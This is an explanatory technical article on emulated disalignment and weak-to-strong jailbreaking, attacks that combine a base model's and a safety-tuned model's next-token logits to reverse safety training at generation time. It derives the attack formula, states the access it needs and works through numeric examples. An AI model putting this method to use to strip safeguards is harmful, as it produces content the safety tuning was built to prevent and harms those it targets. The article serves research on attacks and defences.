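# Inference-Time Attacks That Reverse Safety Alignment by Contrasting a Model with Its Base

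## Base models, safety tuning and the access the attack needs

Emulated disalignment (ED) is a way to make published language models write harmful text that safety training should prevent. The attacker runs two versions of the same model side by side, one from before safety training and one from after, and compares the probabilities they give to every possible next word. The attacker then shifts the earlier version's probabilities in the direction opposite to the change safety training made, and picks words from the result. The attacker doesn't retrain either model, and the harmful request can stay in plain language.

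*Emulated Disalignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method in early 2024 and appeared at the ACL conference that August. *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a closely related attack, also in early 2024, and its final version appeared at the ICML conference in July 2025. This attack uses the difference between two small models, one safe and one unsafe, to steer a much larger safe model.

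The ED paper describes the two attacks as concurrent and similar, with the main difference being that Zhao and colleagues fine-tune a small model to make it unsafe, while ED uses two existing models without fine-tuning them. But Zhao and colleagues also tested an ordinary Llama 2 base model in the unsafe role, so this difference doesn't always hold.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities together are called the next-token distribution. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the next token is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, most of them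 with probabilities close to zero. A program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If it draws "all", the next distribution gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The program repeats this step to produce a whole response, so each token it picks affects every later distribution.

The network does not output probabilities directly. It outputs a raw score for each token, the logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

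p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which is chosen by whoever runs the model. At T = 1, the probabilities are those the model learned. Lowering the temperature shifts probability toward the likelier tokens, so at T = 0.5 the four figures above become roughly 0.58, 0.33, 0.07 and 0.02. Raising it makes the probabilities more even, and at T = 2 they become 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15. As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the most likely token. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding.

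Because the softmax exponentiates logits, the difference between two tokens' logits determines the ratio of their probabilities. In the example, the logit of "all" must exceed the logit of "the" by ln(0.44/0.33), or about 0.29, whatever the two logits are. Similarly, subtracting one model's logits from another's gives the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, up to a constant that is the same for every token. Anyone who can read the logits of two models can therefore compute which tokens the second favors relative to the first, and by how much, and can add or subtract this logit difference before sampling.

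### Pre-training and safety tuning

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pre-training, they adjust the network's weights, its internal numerical parameters, so that the model gives a high probability to each next token in a very large collection of text. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) lists web pages, textbooks, academic papers, code and synthetic data among the typical training data. Some developers finish pre-training on a smaller, higher-quality dataset, often of mathematics or code. Pre-training produces the base model.

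Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on instructions paired with good responses, with special markers showing where the user's turn ends and the response begins. The model still learns to predict the next token, but only its errors on the response count. Preference training follows and produces the aligned model. Each example has an instruction, a response that people (or another model) preferred and a response that they rejected. Training raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Both stages teach safety through their data. Some demonstrations decline harmful requests, and the preferred response to a harmful request is the safe one.

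Besides refusal, these stages teach the model to answer harmless questions helpfully, to stop when the answer is complete and to write in the register of an assistant. The difference between the base model and the aligned model therefore mixes these changes with the change in safety.

Zhou and colleagues' ED paper uses "pre-trained" a little loosely to mean any model before safety alignment, including Alpaca, which has instruction tuning but no safety guidelines.

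A base model is trained only to produce plausible continuations, so it may not answer a question correctly or at all. Chan and colleagues give the example of a textbook that prints a wrong answer and then explains the mistake. A base model that has learned this pattern may follow "Answer:" with an error, which is consistent with its training objective. Given any request, it may also answer, list further questions or repeat the request. Researchers who want replies from a base model therefore wrap the query in a template, such as a short dialogue between a user and an assistant, which makes a reply the most likely continuation.

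Measurements show that base models refuse harmful requests fairly often, although the usual account is that they seldom do, and plain next-word prediction gives them no special reason to. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Conmy and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models and their chat versions, and counted a response as a refusal if it opened with a stock refusal phrase. On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and the chat versions refused 90%.

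One suspected cause of these refusals is that ChatGPT transcripts leaked into the pre-training text. This cannot fully explain them, because LLaMA 1 7B also refused about half of harmful requests, and its pre-training data predate ChatGPT. Its refusals were different, though. They were short and blunt, and were often statements that it did not understand or was not able to help. Commenters on the article pointed out that Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pre-training data, and that Qwen2's pre-training data had included instruction examples. Another test in the comments used Pythia 12B, an older model with a public training set. It refused only 13% of harmful requests, but refused all of them when the prompt opened with a line describing a helpful and polite assistant, so a base model's refusal rate depends partly on the template around the question.

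Newer base models refuse at similar rates. In a small test in *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that base Llama-3-8B refused 48% of harmful queries and base Qwen-2.5-7B refused 35%. On 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, Llama refused 55% and Qwen 61%. The team then looked for the neurons that produce these refusals. Switching off a selected set, under 1% of the candidates, reduced HarmBench refusals to zero in Llama and 0.6% in Qwen. When the team switched off the same number of neurons at random, Llama still refused 38% of the time but Qwen only 23%, so the evidence for a dedicated refusal mechanism is stronger in Llama.

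Safety tuning strengthens a tendency to refuse that base models often already have, so an attacker who simply switches to the base model still meets some refusals. Partly for this reason, Zhou and colleagues designed ED to treat the base model as a strong starting point for harmful output and to use the aligned model to push beyond it, a more ambitious goal than getting round the aligned model's refusals.

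### KL divergence

To say how far tuning has moved a model, researchers need a measure of the gap between two distributions. The common one is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For distributions P and Q over the same tokens it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) ln(P(i) / Q(i))

which is the average, over tokens drawn from P, of the log of the ratio between the two probabilities. Suppose that only two tokens could open the response to a harmful request, "Sorry" and "Sure". The aligned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, and the base model gives them 0.5 each. The divergence of the aligned model from the base model is then 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), or 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368. It would be zero if the two models agreed exactly, and it can never be negative. The order of the models matters: measured from the base model's side, the same pair gives 0.511.

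Developers often add a KL penalty to preference training so that the tuned model stays close to its base model, and the mathematics of ED starts from that penalty. Researchers also compute KL divergence at each position of a response to see where the predictions of a safe and an unsafe model differ.

### What an attacker can change

Attacks on safety tuning differ in which part of the process the attacker alters. The ED paper divides them into input-space attacks, which work through the prompt, and output-space attacks, which work on the token probabilities. Zhao and colleagues classify them by whether the attacker controls the input text, the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation), the weights or the decoding settings. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines tampering as a change to a model's weights or to its latent representations, also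 called activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes between text and logits. Together, these schemes give four places to attack: the prompt, the weights, the activations and the output probabilities.

A prompt jailbreak changes only the model's input text. People write some of these prompts, and other language models write others. A search program can also find them by using the model's gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would alter the output. Only the gradient search needs access to the model's internals.

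Attacks on a model's weights usually involve further training. A small number of harmful examples can be enough to suppress refusals, and methods that train only a small set of added parameters have reduced the compute needed. Fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens refusals unintentionally.

Activation attacks change a model's computation while it runs, without retraining it. In a research setting, Kissane and colleagues found a direction in the activations that separates harmful from harmless instructions and removed it at every layer. Two of their three base models then almost entirely stopped refusing. The same operation can be written as a permanent edit to the weights, so the distinction between tampering with activations and tampering with weights is partly a matter of convenience.

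ED attacks a model's output probabilities. It changes them after the network has finished its computation and before the program draws a token, so it leaves the weights and activations untouched and doesn't require changes to the prompt. Simpler attacks at this stage search for sampling settings under which the model fails to refuse, or force chosen words at chosen positions. ED and weak-to-strong jailbreaking add a second source of probabilities for comparison. Qian, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models*, treat such "contrastive decoding attacks" as a separate class, alongside prompt manipulation.

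This class of attack attracts interest partly because it needs little computation. Zhao and colleagues estimate that a gradient search for a prompt takes about a thousand forward passes (runs of the model) and a hundred backward passes (gradient calculations, which take more computation). Fine-tuning takes about a hundred backward passes. Their own attack takes one forward pass and no backward pass, although this count leaves out any fine-tuning of the small unsafe model. ED requires no training, so it avoids that extra computation.

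Someone who holds a model's weights can also attack it in other ways. Hossain and colleagues ran nine tampering attacks, eight on weights and one on activations, against 21 open-weight models, some with built-in defences. They scored harmful compliance from 0 to 1 and allowed a model to lose at most a tenth of its score on a test of general ability. For every model, the most effective attack scored above 0.74. ED is therefore one of several ways to make a model comply with harmful requests, and it is of particular interest because it requires so little.

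### The two requirements

Zhou and colleagues state that the attacker must be able to read the full next-token distribution of both models at every step, and that the two models must share a vocabulary.

ED needs both conditions because it compares the probabilities that the two models assign to each token, given the same partial response. It can't make this comparison if either probability is missing, and a list of the five most likely tokens omits nearly the whole vocabulary. If the models divide text into different tokens, the entries in the two lists don't correspond, and the token boundaries soon stop matching. Qian and colleagues consider this dependence on identical tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) and vocabularies the main weakness of the whole class of attacks. Both founding papers leave services that show users few or no probabilities to future work.

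Open-weight models of one family satisfy both conditions without any effort by the attacker. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own machine and read the logit for every token in the vocabulary. The aligned model starts as a copy of the base model, and developers normally keep the tokenizer when they tune it. The attacker still needs enough computing power for both models to process every token of the response. ED could work from the probabilities alone, without the weights, but in practice the people who can see complete distributions are mostly those who already have the weights.

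The attack can pair models from different families or developers. The Llama-1, Llama-2 and Alpaca families share a vocabulary, and Zhou and colleagues successfully attacked pairs mixed across them, though pairs from the same family generally worked better. Two of their four main pairs, Llama-2 with Llama-2-chat and Mistral with Mistral-Instruct, are a developer's own base and chat releases. Another pairs Meta's Llama-1 with Vicuna, a chat model that outside researchers built from it. A developer can make its own pair unusable by withholding the base model or the output probabilities, but a developer that publishes only a base model cannot control whether someone else releases an aligned model to pair with it.

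## How the difference between two models acts as a safety reward

The log-ratio of a response is its log-probability under the aligned model minus its log-probability under the base model. It is positive if tuning made the response more likely and negative if less likely. Under a standard mathematical description of preference training, the log-ratio equals the reward the training maximized, apart from a constant for each prompt. Zhou and colleagues build ED on this result. They reason that if the tuning was for safety, the log-ratio should be higher for safe responses than for harmful ones. Anyone with both models could then compute a safety score without the developer's data or reward model.

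### Alignment as a reward minus a penalty

The description comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of preference training. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the developer fits a reward model, which gives each response a number, to their choices. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person's choice depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

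P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses and r is the reward. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response whose reward is 2 higher than the other's has about an 88% chance.

The developer then tunes the language model to earn high rewards while staying close to the model it started from. If π stands for the tuned model's distribution over whole responses, training looks for the π that maximizes

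E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖base)

where E is the average over responses drawn from π, and the positive number β sets how much the model pays for moving away from the base. Without the penalty, the best policy would be to give the highest-scoring response every time. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it preserves the variety of the responses, and it keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

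### The solution and its inversion

This problem has an exact solution. The KL divergence is also an average over responses drawn from π, so both terms fit into a single average, E[r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / base(y|x))]. Dividing by −β turns the task into minimizing

E[ln(π(y|x) / base(y|x)) − r(x, y) / β]

Now take the base model's probability for each response, multiply it by exp(r/β), and divide by the total so that the results sum to one:

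p*(y|x) = base(y|x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The total, Z(x), is the sum of base(y|x) exp(r(x, y) / β) over every possible response. In terms of p*, the quantity to be minimized is KL(π‖p*) − ln Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, so the minimum is at π = p*, where the KL divergence is zero. The ideal aligned model is therefore the base model with every response reweighted according to its reward. Zhou and colleagues measure the reward in units of β, which removes β from the formula and leaves aligned = base × exp(reward) / Z.

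In the earlier example with two possible openings, "Sorry" and "Sure", the base model gives each a probability of 0.5. Suppose the reward is ln 9, or about 2.197, for "Sorry" and zero for "Sure". The exponentials of these rewards are 9 and 1. Multiplying each by 0.5 gives 4.5 and 0.5, which add up to Z = 5. Dividing by Z gives 0.9 and 0.1, the aligned model's probabilities in that example.

Taking logarithms and rearranging recovers the reward from the two models:

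r(x, y) = ln(aligned(y|x) / base(y|x)) + ln Z(x)

The log-ratios in the example are 0.588 for "Sorry" and −1.609 for "Sure". Adding ln 5, or 1.609, to each restores the original rewards of 2.197 and 0.

Nobody can compute Z for a real model, because it is a sum over every possible response. But Z is the same for all responses to one prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one response's reward from another's. The log-ratios of "Sorry" and "Sure" therefore differ by 2.197, as their rewards do. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if two reward functions differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt alone, they produce the same preferences and the same optimal model. Z matters only when comparing responses to different prompts. If a response to one prompt has a log-ratio of 2 and a response to another has a log-ratio of 1, we can't tell from those numbers which response is safer.

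### From a training method to a tool for generation

Rafailov and colleagues credit the closed-form solution to earlier work on reinforcement learning. Their contribution was to use the inverted form for training. Since preferences depend only on differences in reward, they could replace the reward with the log-ratio and tune a model directly on pairs of responses, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. This method is called direct preference optimization (DPO). On a summarization task judged by GPT-4, summaries from the DPO model beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the usual reinforcement learning algorithm. The log-ratio can therefore serve as a reward during training, at least in models of up to 6 billion parameters, the largest they tested.

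Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, applied the identity to text generation. They pointed out that it holds for any fine-tuned model, whatever the training method. If the reward is defined as the log-ratio, then base × exp(reward) is base × (aligned / base), which is the aligned model, and Z equals 1.

Every fine-tuned model is optimal for its own log-ratio, including a model tuned to write poetry, so the identity alone cannot establish that a particular log-ratio measures safety. That has to be tested empirically. The log-ratio may also differ from the reward the developer used, since real training stops short of the optimum and often has several aims. Zhou and colleagues describe the calculation as "reverse-engineering" a developer's private reward function, which is accurate only to the extent that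 training matched the idealized description.

### What one token's log-ratio measures

The reward applies to a whole response, but a model generates one token at a time. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so its log-ratio is also a sum over tokens. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) derives what each term means. Every partial response has a value, which is a kind of average of the rewards of the base model's possible completions, weighted toward the higher rewards. If rewards and values are measured in units of β, a token's log-ratio is the change in value from adding that token. The value before the first token is ln Z, so the token log-ratios of a complete response add up to its reward minus ln Z.

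"Sorry" can therefore have a high log-ratio at the start of a response because responses that begin with it tend to earn high rewards, even though the word is not safe in itself. *From r to Q* (2024) similarly shows that a language model's logits can always be read as optimal values of this kind for some reward. This is why a program can use the difference between two models at every step, before it has a complete response to score.

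### The check on four model pairs

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the log-ratio acts as a safety score. They took harmful queries from Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset, which gives two responses to each query and labels the one people preferred. They treated the preferred response as safe and the other as harmful. For comparison, they also scored harmful responses that belonged to a different, randomly chosen query.

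The log-ratios scored safe responses higher than harmful responses to the same queries in all four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models tested: Llama-1 with Vicuna, Llama-2 with Llama-2-chat, Mistral with Mistral-Instruct, and Alpaca with Beaver, a safety-tuned version of Alpaca. This held even though the aligned models came from different developers and were trained with different methods.

However, this evidence is weaker than a standard test of a reward model, because the paper does not report how often the log-ratio ranked the safe response in a pair above the harmful one. The published plots show only the lowest 15% of each distribution, so they support the narrower claim that harmful responses received very low scores more often than safe ones. The labels are also relative, since the preferred response is only the better of two and may itself be poor. Length could also affect the scores,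 because the log-ratio is summed over tokens and not corrected for their number.

### Adding a small pair's difference to a larger model

Before ED, researchers used the same difference to make models more helpful. Mitchell and colleagues call it the "behavior delta" and add it to a different base model, usually a larger one:

ln p(large base) + [ln p(small chat) − ln p(small base)]

They call this emulated fine-tuning, because the sum approximates the result of fine-tuning the large model without actually training it. The result is not exact because the program rescales the probabilities to sum to one at each token, whereas the exact solution has a single Z for the whole response. One of their examples is a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small base model gives high probability to his year of birth as well as to two cities. The small chat model favors cities but is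 unreliable about which one. The large base model gives more probability to the right city, and adding the small pair's difference makes the year an unlikely answer.

The experiments covered Llama-1 (with Vicuna as the chat model), Llama-2 and Falcon. The small models had 7 billion parameters, and the large base models had 65, 70 and 180 billion respectively. For each family, Mitchell and colleagues generated responses to 256 prompts from the Helpful-Harmless dataset and 256 from ELI5, a collection of questions from Reddit, and GPT-4 graded them. Combining a large base model with the difference between a small chat model and its base captured nearly 70% of the improvement in factual accuracy that a large chat model has over a small one. Combining a small base model with the difference between the two large models mainly improved helpfulness. The grades are somewhat uncertain because GPT-4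 and human workers agreed only 61% of the time on whether a response contained a factual error. However, when the team examined 30 of the disagreements, GPT-4 was right in 77% of them.

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) tested the same calculation on established benchmarks in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, calling it proxy-tuning. They added the difference in logits between Llama-2-chat 7B and Llama-2 7B to the logits of the 13B and 70B Llama-2 base models. Averaged over five measures, this closed 91% of the gap between each base model and its chat version at 13B and 88% at 70B. The table gives the 70B results, with the 7B chat model for comparison.

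| Measure (%) | 7B chat | 70B base | 70B base plus 7B difference | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, win rate on open-ended instructions | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GSM, accuracy on arithmetic word problems | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| ToxiGen, toxic continuations (lower is better) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA, correct multiple-choice answers | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
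| TruthfulQA, true and informative answers | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

The results varied widely around the average. The difference borrowed from two 7B models closed only about half of the gap on arithmetic, but it closed the whole gap on ToxiGen, where the prompt lists hateful statements and the model should decline to continue them. The ToxiGen result is the most relevant to the safety of chat models, because the difference was enough to stop a model ten times larger from producing toxic text on this test. The difference can therefore transfer at least some safety behavior between models, and weak-to-strong jailbreaking later used the same kind of transfer to remove safety behavior.

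These experiments needed models with the same vocabulary. Hayase, Liu and colleagues removed that requirement in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2026, first released in 2025) by converting each model's token predictions into predictions of the next byte, the unit in which computers store text. They then added the difference between the predictions of OLMo 2 1B Instruct and OLMo 2 1B to those of Llama 3.1 8B, a base model from another developer with a different tokenizer. Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, rose from 0.88% to 33.5%, the same as that of the small instruct model. Its accuracy rose from 55.3% to 76.6% on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 27.8% to 59.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, well above the small instruct model's 51.9% and 35.2%. None of these benchmarks measures safety, but the results suggest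 that this kind of arithmetic doesn't require models with a common tokenizer.

### What else the difference contains

The derivation assumes a single round of training that starts from the base model. Most chat models go through at least two. In the work of Rafailov and colleagues, the reference model is one that has already had supervised fine-tuning, so their log-ratio covers the preference stage alone. ED compares the aligned model with the model before either stage. Its log-ratio is the sum of two parts:

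ln(aligned / base) = ln(aligned / fine-tuned) + ln(fine-tuned / base)

Only the first part corresponds to the reward from preference training. The second reflects what the model learned by imitating demonstrations, including refusals and the general habits of a chat assistant.

The share of the log-ratio that reflects safety differs among Zhou and colleagues' four pairs. Llama-2-chat had both supervised tuning and RLHF, with safety as an explicit aim. Vicuna is Llama-1 fine-tuned on users' conversations with ChatGPT, so its whole log-ratio comes from imitation, and it could learn safety only from the examples of it in those conversations. Mistral-Instruct relies on its system prompt to reinforce safety. The Alpaca pair should give the cleanest safety signal, because Alpaca could follow instructions before the safety tuning that produced Beaver.

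To see which tokens the difference promotes, Liu and colleagues compared the 13B base model with its proxy-tuned version on TruthfulQA, a set of misleading questions, and listed the ten words whose probability rose most. Several were ordinary connectives and openings, such as "Here", "Additionally" and "While". Others belonged to cautious phrases, such as "provide" in "I cannot provide" and "personal" in "I don't have personal". In arithmetic answers, the difference raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 on the left side of equations, where the model sets up the calculation, and 0.056 on the right side, where only one answer is correct. They concluded that tuning mainly affects reasoning and style and adds little knowledge. As they scaled the difference from 0.2 to 2 times its original size, answers became steadily more truthful, but their informativeness peaked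 at 0.4, possibly because a stronger push made the model decline more often.

The difference also varies in size along a response. Mitchell and colleagues found that adding a larger base model's knowledge to a small chat model changed the probabilities substantially at only a few tokens. They warned that the ratio of two very small probabilities can be large but meaningless, which could promote tokens that are unlikely under both models. Leaving the least likely tokens unadjusted reduced factual errors slightly, from 0.300 to 0.289 per prompt, but stricter versions of this filter raised them to about 0.35. Noise from these ratios was therefore not a serious problem in their setting, where the difference kept its original sign.

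A more basic problem is that log-ratios may track wording rather than meaning. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained two kinds of reward model on the same data. One scored a response by its log-ratio. The other used an added output layer that computes a score from the network's internal representation of the response. In a controlled test, the training data favored four responses that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. Both kinds of model ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases of the responses, the model with the output layer was still perfect, but the log-ratio was right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the log-ratio almost reversed the intended preference. This happens because tokens share a fixed total of probability, so training that makes one phrasing more likely can take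 probability from other words that would fit in the same place, even if they mean the same thing.

The gap was smaller on realistic data. After training on UltraFeedback, a large set of general preferences, the log-ratio ranked 65% of new pairs correctly, compared with 75% for the output layer. When responses were paraphrased or translated, the log-ratio scored 60% and the output layer 67%. The log-ratio did better on mathematics and code, which were far from the training data, scoring 72% against 62%. Razin and colleagues trained these models as reward models, so the numbers do not apply directly to a published base model and its chat version. But the same competition between tokens occurs whenever training raises the probability of particular responses. A chat model's log-ratio may therefore reward stock refusal phrases more reliably than safe answers in unusual words.

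Training on safety alone can produce a purer safety signal. Mitchell and colleagues used DPO to tune two copies of Llama-2 7B, one only on comparisons of helpfulness and the other only on comparisons of harmlessness. This gave them two separate log-ratios that they could mix in any proportion during generation, moving the responses smoothly between more helpful and less harmful without retraining. When a developer releases a single chat model, outsiders get only the combined difference between that model and its base, so an attacker who reverses its sign also pushes against helpfulness, chat format and style.

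## Reversing the reward during text generation

ED treats the log-ratio as a safety reward and favors responses that score low on it. Zhou and colleagues reverse the sign of the reward in the training problem described above and show that the solution depends only on the probabilities of the base and aligned models. An attacker can therefore sample from an approximation of the reversed model without training it.

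### Deriving the formula

Zhou and colleagues replace the reward r with −αr and call the new problem disalignment. The goal is now to maximize

E[−α r(x, y)] − KL(π‖base)

The contrast strength α is a positive number that sets how much a low reward is worth compared with staying close to the base model. With the reward again in units of β, the earlier solution still holds, with −αr in place of r:

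disaligned(y|x) ∝ base(y|x) exp(−α r(x, y))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to": the probabilities come from dividing each result by the total over all responses. Z(x) cancels as before, so substituting the log-ratio for the reward gives

base × exp(−α ln(aligned / base)) = base × (base / aligned)^α = base^(1+α) / aligned^α

This is the ED formula. Safety tuning multiplied the base probability of each response by some factor, and ED divides the base probability by that factor raised to the power α. In the earlier example, the base model gives "Sorry" and "Sure" 0.5 each, and the aligned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. At α = 1, the formula gives 0.25/0.9 = 0.278 for "Sorry" and 0.25/0.1 = 2.5 for "Sure". Dividing both by their total gives 0.1 and 0.9, which are the aligned model's probabilities swapped.

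With the reward in its original units, the exponent is −αr/β, so only the ratio of α to β matters. In the ideal case, halving the penalty β doubles every log-ratio, so an attacker gets the same reversed model with half the α. The attacker therefore needs a smaller α when safety tuning is stronger. This agrees with a controlled experiment by Zhou and colleagues, in which the attack generally needed a smaller α to work on the most strongly tuned models.

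To generate text, a program runs both models on the prompt and the partial response, and combines the two logits for each token:

combined logit = (1 + α) × base logit − α × aligned logit

It then samples a token as usual and adds it to the text for both models.

### One line through both models

The ED formula belongs to a family that researchers also use for harmless purposes. Consider the distributions

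base^(1−λ) × aligned^λ

each divided by its total. At λ = 0 this is the base model and at λ = 1 the aligned model. Values in between give partly aligned models, and values above 1 push further in the direction of the tuning. Setting λ = −α gives ED, which starts at the base model and moves away from the aligned one.

*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method to help developers choose β, which normally means tuning a separate model for each value they try. The paper proved that the ideal model for a penalty of β/λ lies on this line, so a developer can approximate it with one tuned model and its starting point. Generation then takes about twice the time and memory.

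Their example with Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, shows the effect on safety. The user asked for help with a fraud. At λ = 0 the response gave steps, and at λ = 1/6 it opened with a disclaimer and then offered an overview. At λ = 1 it contained advice against the crime. At λ = 10 it still included a warning, but words had begun to run together. The starting model here had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, unlike ED's usual base model.

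Liu, Guo and colleagues also compared the imitated models with models they retrained. They tuned one model to summarize Reddit posts with a penalty of β = 0.1, then used it to imitate models trained with penalties from 0.2 down to 0.01. A larger model, PaLM 2, judged summaries of 1,000 posts. The imitated and retrained models performed similarly, even at λ = 2, 5 and 10, where the combination extrapolates beyond the tuned model. These tests used only positive values of λ, so they support the general method but provide no direct evidence about the negative values that ED uses.

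Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) did try negative values of λ in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, for a harmless purpose. They trained an added layer that shortens a reasoning model's reasoning. The model reasoned at its original length at λ = 0 and more briefly at λ = 1. Below zero, it reasoned for longer than at λ = 0, which improved a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems by nearly 4% on average. A negative λ thus reverses whatever the tuning changed, and it produces harmful text only if the tuning had made the model safer.

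Zhou and colleagues also give a second interpretation of ED, as a form of contrastive decoding. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, developed that method to improve ordinary writing. Small language models repeat themselves and drift off topic more than large ones. The method therefore favors tokens to which a large "expert" model gives a much higher probability than a small "amateur" model does, which reduces the faults that the small model shows more strongly. In ED the base model takes the role of the expert and the aligned model that of the amateur, and the behavior that the contrast amplifies is harmful text, which is more common in the base model. The logarithm of the ED formula makes the connection visible:

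ln base + α (ln base − ln aligned)

The part in parentheses is the contrastive score. The first term keeps the output near what the base model would write, and its relative weight falls as α increases.

### A four-token example

Suppose only four tokens could begin the response to a harmful request. The first starts a refusal, the second starts an answer that complies, the third is a neutral opening that could lead to either, and the fourth is junk, such as a stray piece of code. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.200, 0.300, 0.499 and 0.001, in that order. The aligned model gives them 0.900, 0.020, 0.079999 and 0.000001. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical. Tuning has made the refusal much more likely, the answer much less likely, and the already rare junk token even rarer.

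At α = 1, the formula squares each base probability and divides the result by the aligned probability. This gives 0.044 for the refusal, 4.5 for the answer, 3.113 for the neutral opening and 1 for the junk token. Dividing each value by their total, 8.657, gives the probabilities in the table. The last column is the average log-ratio, which stands for the safety reward that ED is designed to minimize.

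| λ | α | Refusal | Answer | Neutral | Junk | Average log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (aligned model) | – | 90.0% | 2.0% | 8.0% | 0.0001% | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | – | 60.5% | 11.0% | 28.5% | 0.005% | 0.09 |
| 0 (base model) | 0 | 20.0% | 30.0% | 49.9% | 0.1% | −1.43 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 3.7% | 45.9% | 49.2% | 1.2% | −2.17 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.5% | 52.0% | 36.0% | 11.6% | −2.86 |
| −1.5 | 1.5 | 0.04% | 30.7% | 13.7% | 55.6% | −4.92 |
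| −2 | 2 | 0.001% | 6.2% | 1.8% | 92.0% | −6.56 |

A moderate contrast of α = 0.5 reduces the probability of refusal from a fifth in the base model to about 3.7%, as the attacker wants. Most of the lost probability goes to the answer, because tuning had cut the answer's probability by a factor of 15. Tuning had cut the neutral opening's probability by a factor of only about 6, so its share hardly changes at first and then falls as α increases.

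Tuning reduced the junk token's probability by a factor of 1,000, the largest change of the four, although neither model would normally choose it. The formula multiplies its base probability by this factor raised to the power α. At α = 0.5, the multiplier is about 32, and junk is still rare. Junk overtakes the answer at about α = 1.4. At α = 2, the multiplier is a million, and junk has almost all the probability.

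### Why too much contrast produces nonsense

The answer's share in the example peaks at about 52%, just below α = 1, and then falls. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models, where the harmful rate (the share of responses that an automatic judge flags as harmful) typically rose and then dropped as they increased α. The trend was the same with two judges.

They compare this with reward over-optimization, a known problem in preference training. A reward only approximates what people want, and training too hard against it produces outputs that score well without being what people want. The last column of the table shows the equivalent for ED. The average log-ratio falls from −1.43 to −6.56, which counts as steady improvement by that measure, but beyond α = 1 the drop comes from junk text, which has a very low log-ratio without being harmful in any useful sense.

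Liu, Guo and colleagues showed the same problem with a reward unrelated to safety. They rewarded a small model for writing summaries within a certain range of lengths. As the length reward increased, the summaries' overall quality fell. A model can earn the full reward by copying the source text and cutting it off at the right length.

Such failures are more likely when λ is outside the range from 0 to 1. Within that range, the formula is a weighted geometric average, which cannot exceed the higher of the two models' probabilities, so a token that is very unlikely under both models stays very unlikely. A negative λ removes this limit, and a large ratio of base to aligned probability can then outweigh a tiny base probability. If α is large enough, the token with the largest ratio becomes the most likely, however small its base probability.

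Extreme ratios do occur in practice. Li and colleagues report that the large model gave the nonsense token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹, while the small model gave it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. The resulting ratio, about 37,500, was higher than that of any sensible continuation. They prevented such choices by considering only tokens at least a tenth as probable as the large model's most likely token. The ED formula has no such filter, so it is exposed to the meaningless ratios that Mitchell and colleagues warned about.

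Too much contrast can even break up words. Li and colleagues describe a tokenizer that splits "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn". After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability close to 0.99, so the ratio of the two probabilities is about 1 and ED leaves the weight of "orn" at about 0.99. Suppose the base model gives an unrelated token a probability of one in a million and the aligned model gives it one in a billion. At α = 1, that token's weight is 0.001, so it is still rarely chosen. At α = 2, its weight is 1, and the program becomes about as likely to choose it as to finish the word.

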